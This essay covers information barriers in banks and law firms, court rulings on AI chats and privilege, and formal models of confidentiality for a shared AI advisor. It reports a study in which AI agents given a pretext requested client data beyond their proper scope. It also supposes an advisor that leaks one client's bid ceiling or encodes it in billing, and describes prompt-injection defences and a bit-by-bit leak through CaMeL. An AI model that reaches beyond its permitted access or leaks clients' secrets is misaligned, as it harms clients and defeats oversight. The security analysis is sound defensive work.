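A bank has less reason to enforce a barrier if it makes money when information crosses it. In January 2011 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $10 million, partly for undisclosed trading fees and partly because, according to the SEC (2011), it had used customers' orders to guide its own trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch to pay $10 million to settle SEC case* (2011) reported that from 2003 to 2005 some brokers told the traders who managed Merrill's own money about clients' trades, and that in a number of instances those traders immediately placed similar trades. One of them replied to a tip that he "always like[s] to do what the smart guys are doing". Merrill had told its clients that it would share their orders on a strictly need-to-know basis, according to an Associated Press report in Investment Executive.

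Morgan Stanley's case involved *block trades*, in which a large shareholder sells perhaps millions of shares to a bank and the bank resells them to investors. The seller wants secrecy because the price may fall if investors learn of the sale in advance. But the bank may be better off if a few of them know. Hedge funds that hear about the block can sell the shares *short*, which means selling borrowed shares and buying replacements later. They will then want part of the block as replacements, so the bank is less likely to be left with unsold shares.

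Two senior Morgan Stanley employees gave chosen investors advance warning of large share sales from at least June 2018 to August 2021, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024). At 1:35 p.m. on 19 March 2019, a shareholder in the company Invitation Homes emailed one of them, the head of the desk, to invite bids for up to 43 million shares. The shareholder thanked him for keeping their discussion confidential. In the same minute, he telephoned a hedge fund. The fund sold short 950,000 shares, worth about $22 million, between 2:10 and 4:03 p.m., while the price fell by 1.3 per cent. Morgan Stanley bid for all 43 million shares at 4:18 and won. It sold 2.5 million of them to the fund and made about $3.4 million on the block. The price might have fallen somewhat anyway, but each one-cent drop cost the seller $430,000.

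Morgan Stanley's policies prohibited these disclosures, and the bank trained both employees on the policies every year. In some cases, to avoid leaks, its staff had even recommended a privately negotiated sale instead of an auction.

A barrier inside the bank also failed. The desk that bought the blocks was on the private side, and it asked public-side traders to help it judge the price. For blocks that did not have to be registered with the SEC, the desk typically skipped the wall-crossing procedure, so the traders it consulted remained free to deal in the same shares. Their division sold some of those shares short while the desk was negotiating. In February 2021 one of these short positions set off a compliance alert, which Morgan Stanley did not review until almost a year later. The reviewer concluded that nobody could have traded on the secret during market hours because the block was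 sold overnight, but overlooked the two trading days on which negotiations were already under way.

The bank paid more than $249 million, according to the SEC (2024), including $138 million in profits from 28 transactions. It also dismissed both employees and acknowledged responsibility in an agreement with federal prosecutors. The former head of the desk paid $250,000, and the SEC barred him from the industry. Tighter access controls would not have stopped him, because he needed the confidential information to do his job.

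### How late the discoveries came

Published accounts of these cases often leave out what first drew a regulator's attention. Virtu's is the clearest, since a routine examination uncovered the open database. At Wells Fargo, supervisors learned of their own department's review because the SEC had charged the broker. Mizuho withdrew its head trader's access only after it heard that the SEC was investigating. Specialists from the SEC's Analysis and Detection Center worked on the Morgan Stanley case, but the SEC has not said whether they spotted the trades or someone else reported them.

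| Firm | Conduct | Settlement | What the SEC said about use of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, squawk boxes | 2002–2004 | 2009 | Day traders bought and sold ahead of clients' orders |
| Merrill Lynch, own trading | 2003–2005 | 2011 | The firm's traders copied clients' trades |
| Goldman Sachs | 2006–2011 | 2012 | Serious risk that analysts would reveal new ratings early |
| Wells Fargo | 2010 | 2014 | A broker and his customers traded before a takeover |
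| Deutsche Bank | Before late 2016 | 2016 | Weak safeguards for analysts' unpublished views |
| Mizuho | 2012–2014 | 2018 | Hedge funds received order details; no unlawful trading alleged |
| Morgan Stanley | 2018–2021 | 2024 | Funds sold short before block trades |
| Virtu | 2018–2019 | 2025 | The firm's traders had access; use unknown |

The delay matters because clients keep confiding in a firm until they learn that something is wrong. According to the SEC, most of the shareholders who invited Morgan Stanley to bid in auctions would have excluded it if they had known or suspected what its employees were doing. The case over Virtu's database problem finished more than six years after the problem ended, and Virtu's clients still do not know whether anyone used their data.

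### Looking for leaks in trading data

Researchers can look for leaks without waiting for a regulator, by checking whether people who might have known a secret made unusually good trades. A bank that advises a company can become a temporary insider, which must report its trades in that company's shares to the SEC. Avci and colleagues used these reports to estimate what advisers earned by trading in their own clients' shares. Banks and other investment advisers beat the market by more than 25 per cent on average. From 2002, after Congress had let commercial and investment banks merge, they appeared to earn more than 40 per cent by trading on bad news about the client.

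Avci and colleagues conclude that banks trade on their clients' secrets and that barriers have been only somewhat effective. They want strict enforcement of the Volcker Rule, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to stop banks from trading for their own profit. Returns this large are hard to dismiss, but they don't prove a leak. A bank that knows an industry well may pick good shares without using secrets, and a few very profitable trades can raise the average.

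A more demanding test would compare the bank's trades in its clients' shares with its trades in similar companies it was not advising. It could also compare trades in the same company before and after the bank took on the work. If the traders did well only while their colleagues had confidential information, skill would be a poor explanation. Even then, the data would not show how the information reached the traders. A banker might have told a trader, or an executive above the wall might have approved the trade knowing about the deal.

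The result also depends on which trades a researcher examines, so a study could find little leakage in one set of trades while information leaks through others. The day traders listening to Merrill's squawk box gained about 0.6 per cent in roughly half an hour. A study of returns over several months would probably miss these gains, as would a study of only the bank's own accounts, because the traders worked for other firms. A study of trading just before takeovers would miss Mizuho's buybacks.

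### Which failures an outsider could catch

The worst of these failures happened despite written rules against them, so an auditor who read only the rulebooks would have missed them. Merrill Lynch prohibited front running, Mizuho prohibited its traders from viewing other desks' orders, and Morgan Stanley prohibited the disclosures that its employees made for three years.

Excessive access is the easiest failure to check for without learning any secrets. At Mizuho, an auditor could have compared the accounts that opened the buyback system with a staff list and found the head trader's among them, without seeing any orders. At Virtu, the shared passwords alone would have been a finding, because a log of generic accounts doesn't show who used them.

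Detecting failures of review requires more intrusion. To discover that Wells Fargo was closing its lookbacks too easily, someone had to redo a few closed cases, which meant looking at customers' trades. A deliberate leak by someone entitled to the secret may show only in its effects. In the Invitation Homes sale, the timing of the phone calls and short sales is suspicious even without a recording. The Goldman analyst's remark is even harder to detect, because a reviewer would have to know both what the analyst said and what the analyst was about to publish to recognise it as a possible hint.

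These cases don't show how often barriers fail. If regulators caught ten leaks in a decade, there might have been ten in all or a thousand. The leaks they catch are also not typical, because a leak is easier to find if it produces repeated, profitable trades and the firm has kept its messages and call records. Poor records can protect a firm from the more serious accusation, as at Virtu, where nobody could establish whether a trader had used the data. Some of the cases, however, may not involve a leak.

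Share trades leave records, which greatly helps regulators and researchers find these leaks. But if an AI advisor told Birch that Alder's limit was £840 million, Birch could use that information without buying any shares. The only visible result would be a sealed offer of £842 million, which Birch could also have reached honestly.

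## When do courts trust a firm's barrier between clients?

English courts can forbid a professional firm to act against a former client even if no secret has leaked, unless the firm convinces a judge that its barrier will prevent a leak. The judgments record what evidence firms offered and why judges did or did not believe it.

### Prince Jefri's accountants

The leading case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, hired the accountants KPMG through one of his companies to help with a major lawsuit. KPMG's forensic accountants, who gather financial evidence for litigation, interviewed witnesses, reviewed draft court papers and suggested ideas for cross-examination. They learned what the prince owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. Some 168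 KPMG staff worked for him between 1996 and 1998, and the firm earned about £4.6 million.

KPMG had also audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's reserves, since 1983. The prince had chaired the agency for many years, but in 1998 he fell out of favour and the government began investigating large transfers out of the agency's funds. In July the agency asked KPMG to trace the money. KPMG's partners consulted the firm's solicitors and decided they had no conflict of interest, because the prince was no longer a client. They did not tell him about the new work or ask for his consent. Yet both sides later agreed that his interests were opposed to the agency's and that some of his secrets might be relevant.

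The partners recognised that they had to protect those secrets, so they built a barrier. They put about 50 people on the new project and excluded anyone who held the prince's confidential information. Eleven of the 50 had worked for him before, but KPMG maintained that none of them had learned anything confidential. Most of the team worked in Brunei. Those in London used a restricted-access room in a different building from the forensic department, and the project had its own file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic files of the prince's lawsuit, and its solicitors kept the paper ones.

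The solicitors also interviewed everyone on the new team, who swore that they had none of the prince's secrets. Of the people who had worked for him, 146 confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

A High Court judge ordered KPMG to stop in September 1998. The Court of Appeal then sided with the firm, reasoning that a court could balance a client's confidence against other duties, according to the case summary *Bolkiah v KPMG (A Firm)*. In November the House of Lords unanimously ruled for the prince, although KPMG could continue its ordinary audits of the agency.

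Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, rejected any balancing. A firm must keep a client's secrets, not just take all reasonable steps to do so. The former client has to show that the firm holds confidential information that might be relevant to the new work. The firm must then prove that there is no risk of disclosure. NIPC Law's *Confidential Information* (2006) reproduces a later Court of Appeal summary of these rules, under which the risk must be real and not fanciful but need not be substantial. The older English test was easier on firms. The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* records the judges' objection that it exposed former clients to a risk they had never accepted.

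Lord Hope gave a practical reason for this strictness. After a leak, it may be very difficult to prove how and when the information got out, who passed it to whom, and what damage followed. A former client's protection therefore depends almost entirely on precautions taken beforehand. He also pointed out that the firm chooses whether to accept the new client.

KPMG could not meet this burden. Lord Millett began from the assumption that information moves within a firm unless special measures stop it. Both projects drew on the same department, and staff joined each team from other work and returned to it afterwards, which gave them many chances to disclose information unwittingly. Locked rooms and separate servers could not stop 168 people from repeating what they remembered. According to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls*, Lord Millett contrasted KPMG's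 barrier with those of financial firms, which are permanent and run between separate departments.

He also thought that a barrier should not depend on statements that staff swear for the occasion. Even an honest statement can offer limited protection. An accountant may truthfully swear that she knows none of the prince's secrets and then overhear one a month later, or she may know one without realising where it came from. KPMG lost because it could not show that nobody would leak information, though the judges did not find that anyone had.

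### Two barriers that judges allowed

Four months later, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), a judge of the England and Wales High Court had to decide whether a newly built barrier could ever be good enough. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping 659 members of an insurance syndicate at Lloyd's of London to sue another accounting firm, PKF, and then announced that it planned to merge with PKF. Three of its accountants, and perhaps a couple of secretaries, knew the strengths and weaknesses of the case and the trial tactics. One of the clients testified that even an innocent answer or a silence from these people could give PKF useful information.

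Robson Rhodes' barrister challenged the clients to describe how a harmful accidental leak might happen. Mr Justice Laddie did not require them to, because nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will occur, and the clients did not know who would be working beside whom. The crucial question, he wrote, was "will the barriers work?" An established barrier was more likely to work, but a new one could be enough, so he refused to reject the firm's barrier merely because it was new.

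The judge let the merger go ahead on stricter terms than the firms had offered. Until the case was over, the three accountants could not work in the same premises as anyone connected with PKF's audits of the syndicate or its defence, or have any professional contact with them. He did not forbid social contact, because he thought the risk of a leak at a party was fanciful with the other restrictions in place.

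The order also allowed the clients to send an independent computer auditor into Robson Rhodes to check that the firm had kept one of its promises, which was to delete its electronic files. The clients would pay for the inspection unless the auditor found a breach, in which case the firm would pay. This discouraged pointless inspections.

In *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae* (2006), the Court of Appeal accepted a barrier with much less separation. The American law firm LeBoeuf had advised the investment bank CAIB on its Russian business in the late 1990s. In July 2005, six lawyers moved to LeBoeuf's London office from another firm and brought with them a fraud case against CAIB over share deals from the same period. LeBoeuf's conflict check did not reveal that CAIB was a former client. After CAIB objected, LeBoeuf blocked the new team's access to CAIB's files, and a month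 later it blocked everyone's access.

CAIB accepted that the new team could not get at the files, and it did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. It feared that a careless remark or a raised eyebrow might reveal confidential information, because the department was small and LeBoeuf said it could not practically forbid contact between CAIB's old lawyers and the new team. The first judge thought LeBoeuf had only just shown that the risk was theoretical, and the Court of Appeal saw no reason to overrule him.

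LeBoeuf's position differed from KPMG's in several ways. Its policy for building barriers dated back to at least 1987. Only five people who had worked for CAIB were still there, and only three of them worked close to the new team. They had handled business transactions seven or eight years earlier, which the first judge thought less likely to come to mind than a recent lawsuit. LeBoeuf also gave formal undertakings to the court, which could punish a breach as contempt. The firm promised to put the two groups on different floors and forbid CAIB's former lawyers to discuss the old work, even among themselves. Every April and October it would repeat that instruction, check the barrier and confirm to CAIB in writing that it had done so.

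Still, the court relied heavily on the lawyers' word. CAIB did not challenge their evidence, but it had little to challenge it with, and LeBoeuf itself would carry out the half-yearly checks. Lord Justice Mummery shared the first judge's reservations about whether LeBoeuf should have taken the case at all. NIPC Law found the decision reasonable but preferred a complete ban on acting against former clients, which a firm could apply with a quick search of its client database. Mummery agreed that a ban would be easier to apply and would protect clients fully, but said the law did not require one.

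If a court placed this burden on an AI provider, the provider might find parts of it easier to meet. Judges worried most about what people remember and might let slip, which matters less for a model that starts each conversation with a fresh context. Lord Millett wanted barriers built in from the start, and a provider can do that in its software. But it would have to show that the separation works for every feature it offers, and it could not rely, as LeBoeuf did, on people forgetting secrets after seven years.

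### Screens in American law firms

Each U.S. state adopts its own rules for lawyers, mostly based on the American Bar Association's model rules. Rule 1.9 prohibits a lawyer from acting against a former client in the same or a substantially related matter without the client's written consent. Rule 1.10 generally extends that prohibition to every lawyer in the firm, on the theory that a firm is essentially one lawyer. Courts often explain this by presuming that the lawyer learned the client's secrets and that colleagues in a firm share what they know. A *screen*, a law firm's information barrier around particular lawyers or one client's matter, can rebut the presumption of sharing.

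Under the model rules, a firm can use a screen without the former client's consent mainly when a lawyer brings the conflict from a previous firm. Suppose a lawyer who advised Alder on its bid moves to the firm that advises Birch. The new firm can keep Birch as a client if it promptly bars her from the work, pays her no part of the fee, and sends Alder a written description of the screen. Alder can then ask at reasonable intervals for certificates of compliance signed by the lawyer and a partner. The American Bar Association added this exception in 2009, and some states still do not accept it.

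A barrier would not have helped an American law firm in KPMG's position, because the prince had been the firm's own client. LeBoeuf would have had the same trouble, because the conflict came from work it had done for CAIB itself, even though the lawyers who joined it had brought the new case with them. The American model is stricter here than the English one, since it does not let a firm cure such a conflict by proving that its barrier works.

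The difference between confidentiality and loyalty is clearest when both clients are current. Suppose one law firm advises Alder and Birch on their rival bids, using two teams and a perfect screen. Birch will never learn Alder's maximum bid. But if Birch pays the firm ten times as much as Alder every year, then even with the screen, Alder's lawyers have a reason not to press a legal challenge that would defeat Birch's bid.

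Rule 1.7 therefore deals with current clients separately. If their interests are directly opposed, or there is a significant risk that the firm's other obligations would limit its work for one of them, the firm may represent them only if it reasonably believes it can represent each competently and diligently, and each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. If Alder sues Birch, the firm cannot represent both in that lawsuit even with their consent. English law makes a similar distinction between current and former clients. According to the summary that NIPC Law reproduces, confidentiality is the only duty that survives once a client has left, so the English judges could decide these former-client disputes by looking at the barriers alone.

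Estate agents and stockbrokers have more freedom than lawyers to serve rivals. Their clients know that they act for many competitors, so English courts read into the contract a term that the agent may do so and must keep each client's information confidential, as Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* explains. An AI provider that openly sells to everyone looks more like an estate agent than a lawyer, so Alder could hardly object merely because Birch was also a client. But Alder's knowledge that the advisor had other clients would not amount to consent to steering, just as a homeowner who knows that the agent has other houses to sell has not agreed to be talked into a low price for the agent's benefit.

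### Tools that learn from clients

The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the duty of confidentiality to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. It was especially concerned about *self-learning* tools. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, following the opinion, describes these as tools that learn as they collect more data. The committee warned that such a tool might improperly disclose one client's information even if only lawyers at one firm used it, as quoted in *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, a commentary from the legal software company Zuva.

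A firm therefore cannot solve the problem just by buying a private copy. Two of its lawyers might obey a screen between them perfectly but consult the same tool, and neither would know that the other's client had influenced an answer. According to Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, the committee concluded that lawyers must get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a self-learning tool. To ask for that consent properly, a lawyer needs to know what the tool does with the information, and usually only the provider can explain that.

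The requirement may also miss some risks, because a tool that never trains on clients' conversations can still leak information through memory or document retrieval. The State Bar of California's broader test avoids this gap by covering any material risk to confidentiality. The association's opinions do not bind state bars or courts, and Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that the committee expected its conclusion might change with the technology.

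### Why a confidential conversation may not be privileged

Even if a provider keeps every promise of confidentiality, a court may order someone to hand over a client's conversations. American law has two main protections against this. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The *work product doctrine* covers material prepared for litigation, such as notes on strategy.

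Neither protected the defendant in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Knowing he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's model Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, though he typed in some things they had told him and later shared the results with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude.

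On 10 February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude, and he explained his reasons a week later. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough by itself to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. The conversations were also not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company used them for training and might disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but decided he was not, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and Claude disclaims giving such advice. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an expert they had hired.

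Rakoff added that Heppner had given up any privilege over what his lawyers told him by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

The privacy policy in that case let the provider do far more with conversations than a typical business contract does. Much of Rakoff's objection about confidentiality falls away if the provider agrees not to train on conversations or disclose them. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* points out that his other objections would still apply to employees who are not lawyers. Alder's directors could therefore have no privilege in what they asked the AI about their bid, even with an excellent confidentiality agreement with the provider.

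Other courts have been more generous about work product, in rulings tracked by the law firm Crowell (2026). In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a Michigan judge protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself. He reasoned that people lose work product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to get it to one, and that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person. He did not address attorney-client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). A Colorado judge took a similar view of work product in *Morgan v. V2X* in March.

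Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that judges in Texas and New York also protected such work in June. The New York case is more troubling for a provider's clients because the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly for their opponent's entire ChatGPT account, including every question, uploaded document and answer he had used in drafting his court papers. The judge cancelled the subpoena and wrote that people could reasonably expect some privacy when using these tools.

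These rulings leave much material unprotected. The Texas judge still ordered the litigant to hand over pages that were not work product. A Massachusetts judge refused to protect documents that a man's girlfriend had made with ChatGPT, without his lawyer's involvement, during a dispute over a $2 million loan, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). In October a federal judge in Florida held that using AI neither creates nor destroys work product protection. A party there must show that it prepared each document in anticipation of litigation.

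Much of what companies ask an AI advisor has nothing to do with litigation. If Alder asked what Cedar was worth and how high to bid, it was preparing an offer, so work product protection would probably not apply. If Alder and Birch later went to an American court over the sale, Birch could try to obtain those conversations from Alder or the provider. A judge might refuse the request or restrict who could read them. But one client's secrets can lawfully reach another this way, and no information barrier inside the provider would prevent it.

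The Colorado judge also set conditions for using AI with confidential material from the case. According to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, the parties may enter it only into a tool whose provider has agreed by contract not to train on it or disclose it to third parties. The provider must also let users delete it on request. These terms protect secrets but could hinder an audit. An outside auditor is a third party, so the provider might need permission from the client or the court before letting one read the conversations. By then, the client may have deleted the text that would show whether the advisor had misused it.

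## How can "no information passes" be stated precisely?

English judges asked whether a barrier would work, and they let LeBoeuf continue because the remaining risk was only theoretical. An auditor testing software needs a more exact standard, and computer scientists have been proposing definitions since the 1970s. A lenient one might require only that nobody working for Birch ever opens Alder's files, while a much stricter one could require that nothing Alder does can change anything Birch sees.

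### The bankers' barrier as an access rule

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash turned the bankers' barrier into rules that a computer can enforce. They give each company its own set of files and group competing companies into a *conflict class*. Their *read rule* lets a person open a company's files only if she has already opened some of them or has opened nothing in that company's conflict class. A new analyst can therefore open either Alder's files or Birch's. Once she has opened Alder's, the computer blocks her from opening Birch's. She can still open the files of Elm Bank, a lender that works with both bidders and belongs to a different conflict class.

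The read rule leaves an indirect route. If the analyst copies Alder's ceiling of £840 million into Elm Bank's file, a colleague who works for Birch and Elm Bank can read it there, and neither has broken the rule. The *write rule* closes this route. It lets a person write to a company's file only if the read rule lets her open it and she cannot read any other company's confidential files. The analyst can read Alder's, so she may not write to Elm Bank's. Brewer and Nash prove that under both rules confidential information never leaves its own company's files.

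They exempt information disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. They assume this is possible, but concede that it requires enough data to prevent a reader from working out the source. With only two bidders for Cedar, removing Alder's name from a document would hide very little.

The write rule is too strict for an ordinary office. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that a consultant who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything. The read rule is just as awkward for a shared AI model if the model counts as one reader. Once it had read Alder's documents, it could never read Birch's, so it could serve only one client in each group of competitors. Brewer and Nash show that a bank needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. By the same reasoning, a provider with 40 competing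 clients would need 40 copies of its model. These copies would be identical and serve no purpose, because the rule is meant for readers who remember what they read, and reading a document does not change a model's weights.

Sandhu's solution was to separate a person from the programs running on her behalf. The consultant may work for Alder in one session and Elm Bank in another, but no session may read one company's files and write to the other's. The bank still has to trust the consultant, who could pass on a secret by telephone. In an AI service, the natural counterpart of a session is a conversation.

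If each conversation counts as a separate reader, the provider doesn't need conflict classes, which would be hard to draw up anyway. Brewer and Nash suggest using the business sectors in stock exchange listings, but companies from different sectors can bid for the same target, and they keep their plans secret. If the provider noticed the conflict and refused to advise Birch about Cedar, the refusal would suggest to Birch that it had a rival. It is simpler to treat all clients as competitors and let each conversation open only its own client's files.

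A law firm's agent is harder to restrict, because the lawyer using it may be entitled to open many clients' files. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one arrangement, the agent named the client whose data it wanted, and the software checked only that the user was entitled to that data. Given a plausible pretext, agents asked for data outside their proper scope in 26 of 41 trials, and the software supplied it every time. Baig and colleagues recommend that a verified credential, not the model, determine whose data the agent can reach, and that software beneath the agent enforce the limit.

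Software can also keep the kind of history that Brewer and Nash's rules need. *SPA* (2026) describes a system called FIDES, which labels an agent's context by combining the labels of everything the agent has read. Once an agent had read one of Alder's documents, the software could stop it from writing anywhere Birch could read.

### Comparing what Birch sees with and without Alder

Access rules apply to files, so they miss anything that reaches Birch without a file being opened, such as an unusually quick reply from a shared cache. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a broader condition called *noninterference*, under which nothing one client does changes anything another client can observe. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes it as an equation. For Birch, it becomes:

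output(run(s₀, α), b) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), b)

Here s₀ is the service's starting state, and α is the ordered list of its clients' actions since then. *Run* gives the state the service reaches after those actions. Birch then asks question b, and *output* is the answer. *Purge* deletes all of Alder's actions from the list. The equation therefore requires Birch to get the same answer whether or not Alder ever used the service.

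Suppose Alder types in its limit of £840 million, Birch uploads Cedar's accounts, and Birch then asks how much to offer. If the advisor values Cedar from the accounts alone, both sides of the equation give the same figure. If it instead adds £2 million to the highest limit any client has mentioned, the left side gives £842 million, but the right side cannot, because the purged history contains no limit.

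The equation must hold for every possible history and every question, which is far more than anyone could try. Rushby presents a theorem that makes the task manageable for someone who can read the program. Call two states of the service *alike* if they look the same to Birch. The service satisfies noninterference if it meets three conditions:

- Birch gets the same answer to the same question in any two states that are alike.
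- Any action, taken in two states that are alike, leads to two states that are also alike.
- An action by Alder leads to a state that is like the one before it.

An auditor can check these conditions one operation at a time. Saving a chat to Alder's private history would pass, but saving it to a memory shared by all clients would fail the third condition if Birch could notice the difference.

Language models complicate this because they usually choose their words partly at random, so Birch might get two different answers to the same question even if Alder did not exist. The *probability* of each answer therefore has to stay the same, not just the set of possible answers. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if the system picks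 each of the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for all programs written in a small language designed for AI agents, and a computer checked the proof. A program in this language can clear a conversation, or make a temporary copy and discard it after use. The proof assumes that the probability of each response from the model is fixed by the conversation so far. It therefore covers the software around the model, but it would not cover a provider that retrained the model on Alder's conversations. It also doesn't rule out leaks through how long an answer takes or whether a program finishes.

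Like an information barrier, noninterference doesn't prevent the advisor from steering its clients or giving them the same advice, because Birch would have received the same advice even if Alder had never been a client.

### Leaks through bills and delays

Noninterference covers leaks between clients, but Alder may also worry about leaks to the provider. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. If a provider could confine its advisor this way, that would prevent both self-dealing and a leak to Birch. Lampson observed that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a badly done job, which shows in the program's wrong answers.

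A confined program must keep no memory between runs, because otherwise it could save Alder's ceiling and reveal it to the program's owner the next time the owner ran it. It also cannot safely call any program that is neither confined nor trusted. Lampson thought it impractical to forbid all calls to other programs, since even reading a file involves the computer's operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers must find and block every way information could leak.

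Lampson sorted these escape routes into three kinds. *Storage channels* are files and other records that someone outside can read later. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. If the provider charges by the word, a program designed to leak could adjust the length of its answers so that the bill encoded Alder's ceiling. *Covert channels* are not meant to carry information. For example, one program can signal to another by varying how hard it works the computer, which changes how fast the second program runs. When such signals reveal information unintentionally, they are called *side channels*. If the service slowed down on the night before final offers were due, Birch might guess that somebody else was working late.

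Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into these channels. Alder could agree on the bill in advance, and the system could delay its answers to fit a timetable Alder had set. This can take a lot of resources, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

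### Counting the leak in bits

A *bit* is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Suppose Birch knows only that Alder's ceiling lies between £500 million and £1,500 million, and thinks every figure in that range equally likely. Birch asks whether the ceiling is above £1,000 million and learns that it is not, then learns that it is above £750 million but not above £875 million. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers reduce it from £1,000 million to slightly under £1 million (£1,000 million ÷ 2¹⁰). Birch would then know that the ceiling was between about £839.8 million and £840.8 million, and could win with an offer of £841 million.

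The leakage is Birch's uncertainty about the ceiling beforehand minus its uncertainty afterwards. To the nearest million there are about 1,000 possible ceilings, so Birch starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 1,000). If its bankers had already narrowed the range to between £800 million and £880 million, six or seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the ceiling. The same leak is therefore more dangerous when the rival is already well informed.

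A service that leaks one bit at a time can still give away everything. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents from malicious instructions. When CaMeL blocks a program that is about to reveal a secret, the block itself reveals one bit. A loop outside the protected part can restart the program freely, so an attacker can repeat this until the whole secret is out. A limit on leakage should therefore cover everything Birch can learn over the whole auction, not each answer separately.

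Average leakage can also be misleading. One service might always tell Birch whether Alder's ceiling is above £1,000 million, while another reveals the exact ceiling one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Both leak about one bit on average. But with 1,000 possible ceilings, Birch's chance of guessing the right one on the first try is 0.2 per cent with the first service and about 10 per cent with the second. Alder would have good reason to prefer the first, so an auditor should check a rival's chance of guessing correctly as well as the average leakage.

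### Why a log cannot prove separation

A log records one *run* of a system, meaning the sequence of things that happened. A complete log is enough to check an access rule, such as one that forbids Birch's conversations from opening Alder's files. It is not enough to check noninterference, as Clarkson and Schneider explain, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done in another run, in which Alder did nothing. They call conditions on whole sets of runs *hyperproperties*.

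One of the two advisors described earlier values Cedar from its accounts, and the other adds £2 million to Alder's ceiling. If the accounts happen to lead the honest advisor to £842 million, both advisors give Birch the same answer, and the logs of Birch's conversation are identical. An auditor could tell them apart by running each again with Alder's ceiling changed from £840 million to £900 million and everything else the same. The honest advisor would still answer £842 million, and the other would answer £902 million.

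If a more detailed log recorded Alder's document entering Birch's context, that would be strong evidence of a breach, though it would not show whether the document had changed the answer. A clean log would be weaker evidence of separation, because the information might have travelled by a route the log did not cover, such as response time.

A pair of runs can therefore expose a leak but can't rule one out, because an advisor might, for example, leak only ceilings above £1 billion. Ruling out every leak requires reasoning about all possible pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a way to do this that builds on earlier work. The analyst combines two copies of the program into one, gives the copies different secrets from Alder and the same questions from Birch, and proves that Birch's answers always match. Established proof methods can handle this because each pair of runs is now a single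 run of the combined program.

An audit based only on logs can find breaches but cannot certify that there were none. Logs are more useful alongside a proof that each of the software's answers depends only on the weights, the context and random choices. Given that proof, if the provider has not trained the weights on clients' conversations, a complete log showing that Birch's contexts contained nothing derived from Alder would rule out a leak into Birch's answers. The auditor would still need evidence that the log was complete and that the provider was running the software the proof covers.

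An auditor who tests the service instead must be able to restart it from the same state. Alder and Birch cannot do this with a live service, but a provider could give the auditor a separate copy to test with invented clients. If the model answers partly at random, one pair of runs would show little, so the auditor would have to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appeared. Response times would also have to be compared over many runs, because a single slow reply could have many causes.

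### When some information has to pass

Few useful services could satisfy strict noninterference. Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, give the example of a login screen. Each time it rejects a guess, it reveals a little about the password by ruling out that guess. They conclude that noninterference alone is "too strong to express security properties useful in practice". A shared AI service has similar difficulties. A large job from Alder may delay Birch's replies. If the provider blocks a new kind of attack after finding it in one client's conversations, every other client's service changes too. Giving each client its own computers would prevent the delays, but the provider would lose the savings from sharing.

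Strict controls don't always make an agent much less useful, though. On a set of simulated banking tasks, CaMeL's usefulness fell by half when its policy checks were on. Garby and colleagues' agent, with its own controls always on, did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. These tests involved malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, not rival clients of one provider.

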